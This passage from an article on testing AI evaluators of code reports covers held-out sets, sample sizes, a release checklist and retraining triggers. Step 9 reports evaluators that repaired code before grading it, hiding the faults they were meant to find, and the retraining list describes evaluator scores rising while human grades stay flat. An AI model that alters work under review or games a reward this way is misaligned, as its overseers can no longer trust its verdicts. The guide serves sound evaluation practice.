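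Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39, so the source of the labels changed along with the cases. Wahi acknowledges this, and that the results come from single runs.

He now freezes a held-out set at the start and gives the optimiser none of its cases. In his largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. He considers this good evidence of real improvement, but the held-out gain is only two cases. For comparison, measuring a false-pass rate of about 10% to within 5 points takes roughly 140 faulty reports.

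### A release checklist

1. Write down the use and the errors it can tolerate before looking at results, for example "no more than 10% of faulty reports may pass".
2. Set aside unused test reports, with enough faulty ones to measure that limit.
3. Calculate agreement for each class, and count false passes, false failures and missing verdicts separately. Compare the results with those of an evaluator that passes everything.
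4. Run each report at least three times, and run pairs in both orders.
5. If anyone will act on the evaluator's confidence, check its calibration on the test reports.
6. For choosing between drafts, measure how much of the possible improvement the evaluator captures on drafts of similar quality. For reinforcement learning, measure the rank order and the spread of scores.
7. Test at least one report type and one writing model that were absent from training.
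8. If another model will train on the verdicts, run the 64-report test and have people grade the winners.
9. Read some full evaluations. In *The Verification Horizon*, some evaluators repaired the code before grading it, which hid the faults they were supposed to find.

A failure on the limit from step 1 should block the release even if every average looks good.

### When to retrain

After release, a person should regularly grade a random sample of reports, including ones that the evaluator passed. Several changes call for retraining:

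- The false-pass rate in the sample exceeds the agreed limit.
- A new writing model comes into use, and agreement on its reports is clearly lower.
- Scores bunch near the top and ties become common, so the evaluator can no longer separate good reports from better ones.
- The evaluator's scores rise while people's grades stay flat. The designer should stop using the evaluator as a reward until it has trained on correctly labelled examples of whatever misled it.
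- The company changes its rubric, which makes the old labels wrong.

If the evaluator's verdicts on a fixed set of old reports change without retraining, the cause is probably a change in the prompt, the parser or a tool, and designers should fix that first. After retraining the evaluator, designers should repeat the whole checklist with some new test reports, because they have already used the old ones to make decisions.
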